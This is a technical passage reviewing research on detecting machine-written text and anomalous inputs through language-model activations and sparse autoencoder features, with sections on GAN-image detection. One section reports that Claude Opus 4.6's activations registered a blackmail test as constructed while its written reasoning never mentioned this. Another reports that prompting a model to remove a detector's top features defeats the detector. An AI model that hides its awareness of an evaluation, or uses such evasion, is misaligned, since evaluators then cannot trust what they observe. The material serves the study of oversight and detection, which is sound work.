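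Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this procedure to Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. They used ready-made SAEs with about 16,000 features each, one for every second layer. Their main dataset, COLING, is named after the conference that hosted a detection contest in 2025. Its machine-written text comes from models ranging from older ones such as OPT to GPT-4o and Llama 3. They summed each feature's activations over the tokens and trained XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, on the sums.

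The sparse features separated machine-written from human-written text better than the layer's original activations did, both on texts like the training data and on two test sets from other sources. Layer 16 generalised best. Only 1–2% of the features, roughly 160 to 330, accounted for most of the separation.

The comparison with the original activations wasn't quite fair, because the researchers summed the sparse features but averaged the activations. A sum carries information about text length, which varies a lot between the generators in COLING. Some of the sparse features' advantage may therefore come from the pooling.

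### One feature as a detector

Kuznetsov and colleagues also tested features one at a time. Their simplest rule labels a text as machine-written if the feature is active on at least one token. The table gives the macro F1 of this rule for three features from layer 16. F1 combines precision (the share of texts given a label for which that label is correct) with recall (the share of texts in a class that are labeled correctly). Macro F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, and a perfect score is 1.

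| Kind of text | Feature 3608 | Feature 4645 | Feature 6587 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Finance | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Open question answering | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Wikipedia | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Reddit | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Peer reviews | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| WikiHow guides | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| arXiv papers | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

One feature is nearly enough to separate machine-written from human-written text in medicine and finance, but not in arXiv, where the researchers suspect that GPT models imitate scientific writing more closely. The results also depend on the threshold. Feature 4645's score on finance fell from 0.92 with a threshold of zero to 0.74 with one fitted to the training data.

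Features 3608 and 4645 do worse than chance on text from the older models Flan and T0. Kuznetsov and colleagues take this as a sign that older and newer models write differently. Length could explain part of the result, because models based on T0 wrote much shorter texts and a longer text has more chances to activate a feature. A feature that is active on a random 1% of tokens, whoever wrote them, would be active at least once in about 39% of 50-token texts and 95% of 300-token texts.

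### What the strongest features respond to

Besides reading the texts with the highest sums, Kuznetsov and colleagues steered the model. While Gemma was writing, they changed its activations x to

x′ = x + λAd,

where d is the feature's direction, A is its highest activation in a reference dataset and λ ranged from −4 to 4. GPT-4o then described how the writing changed. By this method, the strongest features correspond to familiar chatbot habits: complicated sentences (3608), confident claims (4645), long introductions (6587), repetition (8264) and formality (14161). The repetition feature alone detected text from GPT-3.5 and its successors almost perfectly.

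In the texts themselves, feature 3608 responds to numbers, brackets and scientific-looking tokens. One text with an exceptionally high value is a list of graduation tips that degenerates into bare numbers up to 90. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of sparse features, links the same feature to mathematical expressions. Steering changes every token, by up to four times the feature's highest recorded activation, whereas in real texts the feature is active on only a few tokens. The label "complicated sentences" therefore describes how steering changes Gemma's writing, but it may not describe what distinguishes machine-written text.

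In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a short description of each feature. To test the description, the model then used it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each of 50 documents. They scored each description by the rank correlation between the predicted and actual responses, and their main filtered detectors used only features whose descriptions scored above 0.7.

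A description can pass this test and still be too broad. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" never appears in any other context in the dataset, the description "the name Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check, about half the descriptions had this problem to some degree.

The features that passed are more ordinary than the style labels from steering. In a set of academic peer reviews, a feature for double colons after bold headings was active in over 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. A feature for "I" at the start of a sentence was active in about 78,000 human-written reviews and 10,000 machine-written ones.

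### The feature that detected full stops

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, including one of text written by people and by ChatGPT-3.5. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of Gemma-2-2B, and kept only the last token's sparse features. One feature alone separated the human text from the machine text with an AUROC of 82%, which would be impressive if the feature recognised machine writing.

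The feature was active mostly on full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and human texts were more likely to end in a space. Because the method used the feature's value at the last token of each text, it reflected this difference in how the texts ended.

The difference doesn't have to be absolute to produce such a score. For a feature that is either on or off,

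AUROC = ½ + (p − q)/2,

where p is the share of machine texts that activate it and q is the share of human texts that do. If 80% of machine texts and 16% of human texts ended in a full stop, a pure full-stop detector would reach 82%.

Kantamneni and colleagues also trained an ordinary logistic regression on the original activations and ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. It too responded most strongly to punctuation, so SAEs did not cause this problem. The sparse feature made the problem easier to notice because public examples of what activates it were already available.

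Any ranking of features finds whatever separates two collections of files, which may include topic, length and how somebody cleaned the files as well as authorship. More texts from the same sources won't help, because they will have the same difference in endings. Researchers can test whether the endings affect the ranking by removing trailing spaces and final punctuation from both classes and ranking the features again. They can also add a full stop to the human texts and see whether the detector's output changes.

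COLING has similar flaws. Its human texts often contain a space before a comma or a comma straight after a line break, probably because of preprocessing, while almost every GPT-4o text contains double line breaks. To find features that respond to some of these quirks, Kuznetsov and colleagues compared human texts with and without the quirks, and kept only the features that ranked among the ten most affected in every domain they examined. Only two of the features found this way were also among the best detectors: 8689, for GPT models, and 14919, for the Bloom family. Both respond to overlong ellipses.

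This is weak evidence that the other features are sound. The search missed several features that respond to Markdown headings, which the researchers later found by hand. Dugan and colleagues trained detectors on the same dataset, and in one of them the strongest sign of human authorship is a comma after a line break. Another sign in that detector is the placeholder "URL_0", presumably left by whoever processed the files.

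Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting quirk can be legitimate evidence if it appears consistently in machine-written text. This seems right for habits of the generator, such as GPT-4o's headings, at least until somebody reformats the text. It doesn't hold for a space or placeholder that the dataset's creators added, because other human text may not have it.

### Prompts that ask for a different style

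Kuznetsov and colleagues' features performed worst on student essays and Yelp reviews, in which the generators imitated human writing. The researchers conclude that detection is easy with a default prompt but hard when the prompt asks for a less formal, more personal style. This is plausible, but they inferred it by comparing different kinds of text, not by giving one generator the same task in two styles.

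In a related experiment, Dugan and colleagues had Gemini rewrite machine-written texts with as few changes as possible, then counted how many of the previously detected texts now passed as human. They tested three detectors on general text and on two sets of peer reviews, so each range in the table covers nine results.

| Instructions for the rewrite | Detected texts that then passed as human |
|---|---|
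| Make it read as human-written | 0–9% |
| Imitate three human examples | 0–15% |
| Follow six rules against common machine habits | 5–31% |
| Remove the detector's own top features, in up to three rounds | 20–97% |

Asking a model in general terms to sound human has little effect on detection, while giving it a list of features to avoid can defeat the detector. This supports the claim that the detectors depend on those features, but publishing the list also helps people evade detection. The experiment doesn't settle how well prompting alone works, because a light rewrite is probably a weaker test than a prompt that sets the style from the beginning.

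### New generators and ordinary detectors

Dugan and colleagues built their detectors by taking sparse features from four layers of Gemma-2-2B, keeping each feature's maximum activation over the text, and training a logistic regression on those values. One version used Gemma and Google's SAEs unchanged. In another, they trained the SAEs further on texts from COLING. A third took its features from a copy of Gemma that they had fine-tuned to detect machine-written text.

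The table compares these with the fine-tuned Gemma itself, with a classifier that uses gram2vec (over 930 counts of things such as punctuation and parts of speech), and with Binoculars, an existing detector that needs no training on these texts. RAID is a separate benchmark. The figures are AUROC in percent, before any filtering by description.

| Detector | Texts like the training data | COLING, first new set | COLING, second new set | RAID |
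|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 99.8 | 92.5 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| Features of the original Gemma | 97.1 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Same, with further-trained SAEs | 97.8 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.3 |
| Features of the fine-tuned Gemma | 99.5 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 91.7 |
| gram2vec | 81.9 | 80.1 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Binoculars | 75.8 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 85.0 |

The fine-tuned model performs best on familiar texts, but not on new ones. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, it detects 53% of machine texts in the second new set, compared with 82% for the original Gemma's features. Fine-tuning probably adapted the whole network to peculiarities of the training data. Keeping only the well-described features lowers AUROC on that set from 95.9% to 95.3% with the further-trained SAEs, and from 94.2% to 88.2% with Google's original SAEs.

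It's unclear how much the SAEs contribute to the results, because the comparison doesn't include a simple classifier trained on the original Gemma's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found such classifiers hard to beat. In their tests, classifiers trained on the last token's sparse features did better than the alternatives on only 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over the text raised this to 19.6%, but it dropped to 8.7% once the alternatives could also use the whole text. The good results on new texts may come mainly from leaving Gemma unchanged.

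The new sets in the table also share sources with the training data, such as arXiv and Wikipedia. The peer reviews allow a stricter test, because Dugan and colleagues trained detectors on one generator and tested them on four others. After training on GPT-4o's reviews, the detector that used the original Gemma's features scored at least 99.5% on reviews by Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. After training on Llama's reviews, it detected 94% of Gemini's reviews at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 34% for the fine-tuned Gemma.

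The features transfer between generators, but the task was easy. ReMoDetect, an existing detector that wasn't trained on these reviews, scored at least 99.3% on every generator. The five generators date from 2024, so text from newer models might not show the same patterns.

### Recognising a model's own output

If each language model leaves its own pattern in its writing, its activations might reveal that pattern when it processes the text. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) tested this with 8,192 BBC news articles and their human-written summaries. Four language models each summarized every article in one or two sentences. For each model, the researchers ran its summaries and the human ones through that same model, averaged one layer's activations over the tokens and trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart. They used the original activations, not sparse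 features.

They compared this classifier with perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token).

If a model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A model's own text should have lower perplexity under that model than a person's text. The table gives AUROC in percent, with and without the article and instructions placed before the summary.

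| Model | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 100 | 99.7 | 99.99 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.99 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.96 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 52.3 |

With the prompt, both methods work, because a model's summary is close to what it would write again. Without the prompt, perplexity is no better than guessing for the Llama models. For Ministral it tends to be worse than guessing, perhaps because the BBC texts were in its training data. The activations still separate the summaries almost perfectly, even though the texts average only 26 to 44 tokens.

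Ardoin and colleagues required every generated summary to end in a full stop, so their classifier could have relied on a flaw like the one behind the full-stop feature. To check, they converted all summaries to lowercase, removed the punctuation and kept only pairs of similar length. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. But every human summary came from the BBC, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the BBC's house style. Their tests on different sections of BBC news can't rule this out.

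The term "self-recognition" also overstates most of these results. The classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's summaries was 98.0% accurate on that model's own text and 98.7% accurate when the machine text came from Ministral, so it had mostly learned to tell machine summaries from BBC ones.

The classifier trained on Ministral was more specific, with 99.9% accuracy on Ministral's text and 77–81% on text from the Llama models. If it correctly labeled nearly all the human summaries, and the classes were equal in size, it identified only about 54–62% of the Llama summaries. A proper test of self-recognition would require training a classifier to separate a model's summaries from those of other models.

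Ardoin and colleagues added one of two random vectors, each with 99.7% of its entries set to zero, to a model's activations while it generated text. They then ran the text through the unmodified model and trained a classifier to tell which vector they had used. With Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score was about 0.99. It fell to between 0.51 and 0.65, close to guessing, when a model of a different architecture had written the text. Information about a model's activations can therefore survive in its text, although the researchers planted that information in this experiment.

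### Test scenarios that a model does not mention

Activations can also mark an input as artificial when the model's written reasoning doesn't mention it. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic examined its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release with natural language autoencoders, in which one network turns an activation into an English description and another rebuilds the activation from that description. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him and never mentioned a possible test, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Such descriptions appeared more than 5% of the time in ten of 16 evaluations, while the model's own text rarely mentioned a test in most of them. The descriptions are right about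 general topics about 64% of the time and about specific quotes or numbers about 24% of the time, so a single description is weak evidence. A detector built on them would also need such descriptions to be rare in ordinary conversations.

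## Choosing the reference data and the feature dictionary

Unlike the text detectors above, a detector for unknown anomalies has only normal inputs to learn from, so its builder must decide beforehand what counts as normal and which features to measure. If the features are the network's own neurons, the detector needs data only for the reference set, but sparse features also require data to train the SAE.

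### Neurons or sparse features

Using neurons avoids training a separate feature dictionary, whose features could differ from one training run to the next. Sparse features are usually easier to interpret, which helps when someone needs to know why an alarm went off, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that they don't reliably detect more.

An SAE's features depend on its training data. Researchers publishing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread trained their SAEs on extra biology text to get better biology features. An SAE trained on general web text may have only coarse features for a specialist subject, and a detector built on it would probably miss fine distinctions in that subject.

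### Anomalies that have no feature

One objection to using SAEs for anomaly detection is that they learn their features from data, so an SAE will have no feature for a kind of anomaly missing from that data. The standard reply is that the missing feature will then show up as error in the SAE's reconstruction of the layer's activations.

Reconstruction error can reveal an anomaly if the known features can't reconstruct it accurately. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and normal inputs only ever activate the first two. A dictionary with features for only those two neurons would reconstruct an anomaly with activations (1, 0, 2) as (1, 0, 0), giving a squared error of 4.

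However, most dictionaries have far more features than the layer has neurons, and combinations of them can imitate many unfamiliar features. In the earlier example of two neurons and three features with directions 120 degrees apart, an unknown fourth feature with direction (0.5, 0.87) is the sum of the first two. An SAE that can use two features could reconstruct it perfectly, and the anomaly would look like two familiar features occurring together. If the SAE can use only one feature, its squared error is at least 0.75.

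A missing feature can therefore raise the error, the number of active features, or both, which is why the "energy score" that Suresh and colleagues use combines the two. A missing feature can also raise neither and only produce an unusual combination of active features.

The reconstruction error is never zero, even on normal inputs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026), SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2 left 10–17% of the variance in its activations unexplained on ordinary web text, so the extra error from a weak feature missing from the dictionary could easily go unnoticed.

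It's also unclear why the autoencoder should be sparse. An ordinary autoencoder, which compresses the activations into a short list of numbers, also rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly. In the three-neuron example, one with two hidden numbers gives the same error of 4. In the two-neuron example, it can rebuild everything, so it misses the anomaly that a one-feature SAE would catch. An SAE differs in that it discards whatever it can't build from a few known directions, rather than whatever lies outside a low-dimensional surface.

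SAEs should therefore have an advantage when anomalies are unusual combinations of familiar features. For other anomalies, there is no general reason to expect reconstruction error alone to detect more or fewer with an SAE than with an ordinary autoencoder, which is simpler to train. The better argument for an SAE is that it also records which features were active and which occurred together.

The objection is weaker if the SAE's training data can include anomalies. Suppose a company has a large archive of unchecked inputs and a small set that it trusts. It could train the SAE on both, then use only the trusted set to record which features are normal. An anomaly might then have its own feature, one that is never active on trusted inputs. The SAE can learn such a feature only if the archive contains enough similar anomalies, so this approach suits auditing stored data better than detecting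 new kinds of anomalies.

### Different seeds, different features

Even with the data fixed, the dictionary depends on the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two Top-k SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs received the same text in the same order, and only their seeds differed.

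The researchers paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained on the same model and data with different random seeds. The SAEs shared only 42% of their features on a smaller model and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 features. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its nearest partner in another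 SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

Two teams with the same network and data could therefore get different lists of normal features, and an input that activates a "never seen" feature in one team's SAE might look ordinary in the other's.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial defence. They trained 96 Top-k SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across seeds. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Unstable features from different runs still occupied much the same region of activation space. This can happen because many pairs of axes describe the same plane, and each run may learn a different pair.

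They checked this explanation with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which shared a plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs tended to find the region these features shared. This shows that unstable features can arise this way, but it doesn't prove that all of them do in a real network.

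Suresh and colleagues claim more broadly that different SAEs span a consistent subspace even when their features differ. That alone is weak reassurance, because thousands of directions will normally span the whole of a layer with a few hundred neurons. They offer more useful evidence from an experiment in which they retrained their SAE from three other random starts, and the energy scores barely changed for either clean stories or stories full of typos. A score that sums over the whole dictionary therefore seems fairly safe from seed dependence, at least for this kind of anomaly, but a detector that relies on a few named features is not.

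The type of SAE also affects how stable its features are. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, only 0.3–0.6% of features were unstable in SAEs with an L1 penalty, compared with 5–12% in Top-k SAEs, but the L1 SAEs explained less of the variance. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of Top-k features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. It worked better to pool the features from several runs, keep those most likely to reappear and briefly train the resulting SAE, which rebuilt the activations about as well as a normal one.

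Discarding unstable features could make some anomalies harder to detect. Unstable features are active on fewer tokens than stable ones (0.18% on average, against 0.44%) and more often respond to word fragments, capitals and punctuation. They hardly matter for reconstructing ordinary text, but some anomalies consist of unusual fragments, capitals or punctuation.

### Whether a feature keeps its meaning on new data

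Even within one SAE, a feature's apparent meaning can also change with the inputs. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features in a Gemma 2 model that indicate whether a question is answerable. They selected features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, and tested them on other kinds of question. In one test, the model had to give the age of either a real celebrity or someone it couldn't know about.

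The best features reached about 80% accuracy on SQuAD itself, while a linear classifier on the original activations reached about 90%. Several features worked well on equations with missing variables, and a few did reasonably well on the celebrity questions, where the linear classifier did badly. The features did badly on yes/no questions. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

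The SAE contained good features for those datasets, but a search on SQuAD failed to find them. Choosing a detector's features with a single reference set carries the same risk. If the chosen features reflect quirks of that set, a change of format could cause false alarms while a real anomaly goes undetected. These tests used labelled questions, so they don't measure anomaly detection directly.

### When the training data is too large

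A language model's training set can contain trillions of tokens, so recording activations for all of it is impractical. The sample size needed depends on what the SAE is for. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to the 500-million-token result, and at 25 million it was closer still.

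The individual features took far more data to stabilize. With Gemma-2-2B and a Batch Top-k SAE, the share that matched the 500-million-token dictionary was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, it rose from 28% to 47%. The criterion for a match was much the same as Paulo and Belrose's. By their criterion, even two SAEs trained on identical data agree only partly, so 100% isn't a realistic target. A detector that uses only reconstruction error can probably work with a small sample, while one that relies on particular features needs more data and a check that those features reappear.

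The sampling method also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens, farthest-point sampling chose activations that were 29% larger on average than those in the full stream. The resulting SAEs reconstructed activations less well, but their features were often easier to describe.

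Random sampling seems a better default for the reference set than deliberately diverse sampling. If the detector's threshold should accept 95% of normal inputs, the sample has to contain rare inputs at their natural rate. A diverse sample would contain too many of them and raise the threshold. It could still be useful for training the SAE, since a random sample may omit rare but harmless inputs.

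### Text sampled from the model itself

Many developers don't publish their training data. The usual substitute is public web text, but a language model can also generate one. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) prompted each model with only its beginning-of-sequence token, sampled text from it, and trained Top-k SAEs on the samples. They suspected that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features partly because their training text is out-of-distribution for the model.

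They used two measures. The shared feature ratio is the share of features that have a partner in an SAE trained with another seed:

SFR = (features whose matched decoder vectors have a similarity of at least 0.7) / (all features).

The fake feature ratio is the share of features that respond too readily to random tokens:

FFR = (features active on more than 10% of random-token samples) / (all features).

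A higher SFR and a lower FFR are supposed to be better. The table compares SAEs trained on the model's own text with SAEs trained on two public collections, the Pile and FineWeb. All figures are percentages, and a dash marks a combination with no published result.

| Model | SFR, own text | SFR, Pile | SFR, FineWeb | FFR, own text | FFR, Pile | FFR, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 52.1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
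| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2 | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.8 | 38.9 | 42.3 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 71.5 | – | – | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29.1 | – | – | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Dictionaries trained on a model's own text are less stable across seeds than those trained on the Pile for all five models that were compared, and less stable than those trained on FineWeb for four. Cho and colleagues write that they are less stable than both for every model, but for GPT-2 they are slightly more stable than those trained on FineWeb. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

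Generated text did better against instruction datasets, which contain tasks and their answers. The Pythia models had not been trained to follow instructions. For Pythia 2.8B, the SFR was 29% with its own text and 13–22% with three instruction datasets. For Pythia 1.4B, the SFR was 71% with its own text and nearly the same with two of the three instruction datasets. The SFR for Pythia 2.8B fell from 29% to 23% when its SAEs used text generated by the 1.4B model instead of its own.

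The fake feature ratio is lower with the model's own text in five of the seven models, but the differences are tiny. For GPT-2, whose SAEs have 12,288 features, the gap between its own text and the Pile is about half a feature, averaged over the two seeds. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap is about 20 features out of 16,384.

The measure is also a strange choice for anomaly detection. It doesn't account for how often a feature is active on ordinary text, so it can't distinguish features that are active on nearly everything from features that are active mainly on nonsense. Features that are active mainly on nonsense would be very useful in a detector.

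Cho and colleagues also trained classifiers on the rebuilt activations, for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. The SAEs trained on generated text came first in 12 of 18 comparisons, some by very small margins.

A model's own samples look like a usable substitute for its training data, clearly better than badly mismatched text and slightly worse than broad web text by the stability measure. However, they are unlikely to cover everything the model has seen. The first tokens of Gemma's samples covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary, and content that a model rarely produces will be rare or absent in the reference set. A detector would then flag some legitimate inputs because the model seldom writes similar text. The experiments did not include models trained to follow instructions.

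Using the model's own output as the reference creates a more basic problem if the detector is meant to catch machine-written text. That output is then normal by definition, and human writing may look unusual instead.

### Comparing features without any data

An image classifier can't generate its own training set, and images from a separate generator have that generator's peculiarities. When the training data is unavailable, *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) instead compares neurons using feature visualisations, which are images optimised to excite a neuron.

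Real images can mislead about what a feature detects when the dataset has no examples of it. One neuron in a CLIP model responds to Star Wars, as its synthetic image shows, but ImageNet has no Star Wars pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that excite the neuron most suggest that it detects something else.

The method starts by making several synthetic images for each neuron. For neurons i and j, it records the average activations of both on i's images as one vector, rᵢⱼ, and on j's images as another, rⱼᵢ. The distance between the neurons is

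d = √((1 − cos(rᵢⱼ, rⱼᵢ)) / 2).

Suppose two neurons, each for a different breed of dog, respond with activations of (10, 8) to the first neuron's images and (8, 10) to the second's. The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0.976, and the distance is 0.11. If neither neuron responded to the other's images, the vectors would be (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the distance would be 0.71. A second version compares the responses of the whole layer instead of the two neurons. An outlier detection algorithm then picks out neurons far from the rest.

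These are anomalous features rather than anomalous inputs. Bykov and colleagues expected many of them to respond to things irrelevant to the task, such as watermarks. They first tested the method on a classifier trained on 200 classes of ordinary photographs and 10 classes of handwritten digits, trying to find the 10 digit neurons from the distances alone. Averaged over five outlier detection algorithms, the AUROC was 89% for the pairwise distance with synthetic images, 90% with real images, and 80% for ordinary correlation between activations on real images. The whole-layer version with synthetic images reached only 76%.

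They nevertheless used the whole-layer version on ResNet18, a standard ImageNet classifier. One of the outliers was a neuron whose synthetic images resembled Chinese characters. On a test set of photographs with and without added Chinese watermarks, its activation separated the two with an AUROC of 94%. In another classifier, DenseNet121, a neuron that detected Latin text scored 84%, and still scored 81% after the researchers retrained the whole network on chest X-rays. They found that neuron only after widening the search from the top 1% of outliers to the top 3.5%.

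A hospital could treat a high activation in a watermark neuron as a sign that something other than the patient is influencing its classifier. But many outliers are harmless, so a person still has to inspect the list. In CLIP, the strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to detect rare but natural things. The method can also miss an unwanted concept that has spread to many neurons, because those neurons no longer look unusual. It also averages away the different meanings of a polysemantic neuron.

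It also assumes that a neuron responds to synthetic images much as it does to photographs. Bykov and colleagues found that the two kinds of image gave similar distances for ResNet18's output neurons. Geirhos and colleagues' results suggest more caution about this assumption in earlier layers.

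## Detecting generated images from unusual neuron activations

Subset scanning scores a new image by searching for the group of neurons whose activations, taken together, are most unusual compared with the reference set. This helps when a generated image disturbs only a few neurons in a layer, because averaging over the whole layer would weaken the signal and checking each neuron separately would raise many false alarms.

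*Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (Cintas, Speakman and colleagues, 2021) used this search to detect images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator than Stable Diffusion. A GAN consists of a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. The paper's method, SubsetGAN, can scan one image or a batch. With a batch, it also looks for the group of images whose activations are unusual in the same neurons.

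### From an activation to a p-value

The method first runs Z real images through the network and records every neuron's activation. For a test image's activation a at one neuron, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of real images with an activation of at least a) / (Z + 1).

If 9 of 999 real images reach or exceed the test image's activation, p is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. Adding 1 to the numerator keeps p above zero when no real image reaches the test image's activation.

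A new real image should produce p-values spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, with about 5% of them below 0.05. This holds whatever the shape of a neuron's distribution, and the p-values put neurons with large and small activations on the same scale. Ties are an exception because, after a ReLU, a neuron may output zero for most real images, and each of those zeros gets a p-value of exactly 1.

### Scoring a group of neurons

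Suppose a group contains N p-values, of which Nα are below a threshold α. Cintas and colleagues tried two scores for the surplus of small p-values. With r = Nα/N, the Berk-Jones score is

BJ = N × [r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α))].

The part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and expected shares. The Higher Criticism score divides the surplus by its standard deviation:

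HC = |Nα − Nα₀| / √(Nα₀(1 − α)), where Nα₀ = N × α is the expected number.

If 12 neurons in a layer of 100 have p-values below 0.05, when 5 would be expected, the Berk-Jones score is 100 × (0.12 ln 2.4 + 0.88 ln 0.926), or about 3.8. The Higher Criticism score is 7/2.18, or about 3.2. If the neurons were independent, the count of 12 would be 3.2 standard deviations above expectation, but neurons in one layer often respond to the same content.

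Those scores cover the whole layer, but the scan can pick a smaller group. For a single image at this threshold, the best group by Berk-Jones is the 12 neurons with small p-values, which score 12 × ln 20, or about 36. An ordinary image with 5 such neurons would score about 15. The search finds a group in every image, so a score means little until we compare it with the scores real images get from the same search. The search also tries many values of α and keeps the highest score.

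### Why sorting is enough

A batch of 100 images has more than 10³⁰ possible subsets, too many to score. For a fixed threshold and group of neurons, ranking the images by their share of p-values below the threshold reduces the number to 100. If a subset includes an image with a share of 20% and leaves out one with 40%, swapping them keeps N the same and increases Nα, which raises the score whenever the subset already has more small p-values than expected. The highest-scoring subset must therefore be the top k images for some k.

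For example, suppose three images have 6, 4 and 0 small p-values across ten neurons, again with α = 0.05. The Berk-Jones score is 11.4 for the first image alone, 16.6 for the first two together and 11.9 for all three, so the scan keeps the first two.

It then holds those images fixed and sorts the neurons in the same way, alternating between the two steps until the score stops rising. The search can end at a group that is only locally optimal, so the method repeats it from several random starts. On a desktop computer, a scan took about one minute for a single image and four minutes for 1,000.

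### Results by layer

Cintas and colleagues tested the method on the discriminator of DCGAN, an early GAN, using real and generated handwritten digits. The table gives AUROC, in percent, for the Berk-Jones score. For batches, AUROC measures how well the score separates those with some generated images from those with none.

| Layer of the discriminator | Batches, 50% generated | Batches, 30% generated | Single images |
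|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second convolution | 100 | 78.1 | 95.6 |
| Third convolution | 37.8 | 38.3 | 52.8 |
| Fourth convolution | 6.2 | 19.1 | 38.0 |

An AUROC of 6% means that the signal is strong but reversed, with batches that contain generated digits nearly always scoring lower than batches without them. This is probably because a DCGAN discriminator normally outputs an estimate of how likely an image is to be real. Generated images should lower that output, but the method looks only for high activations. Scanning a batch makes the reversal worse because an effect that is slight in each image adds up over many images.

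The best layer for detecting generated images differs between networks. In the discriminator of StarGAN, which edits features of faces such as hair colour, the AUROC for single images was 23% at the first convolution, 99.7% at the fifth and 26% at the sixth. For PGGAN, which generates whole faces, the middle layers worked best. At its final layer, only 33% of the images the scan flagged were generated, compared with half of the whole batch, so picking images at random would have done better. Someone trying to detect images from an unknown generator would have no labelled examples for choosing the layer.

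Small differences between layers are probably noise. Cintas and colleagues scanned StarGAN's first layer before and after a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values but keeps all values in the same order. The p-values depend only on that order, so they should be identical at both points. But when edited faces made up 20% of the batch, AUROC was 48% before the leaky ReLU and 69% after it. The difference presumably comes from the random choice of batches and starting points.

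### When few of the images are generated

With PGGAN's best layer, precision was 94% and recall was 90% when half the images in a batch were generated. When only 10% were generated, recall was 94% but precision fell to 48%, so more than half the flagged images were real. Precision tends to fall when the target is rarer, but the scan also wrongly flagged a larger share of the real images. The published figures imply that this share rose from about 6% to about 11%. Cintas and colleagues recommend scanning images one at a time if generated images make up 10% of the batch or less.

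### Generated images that lower activations

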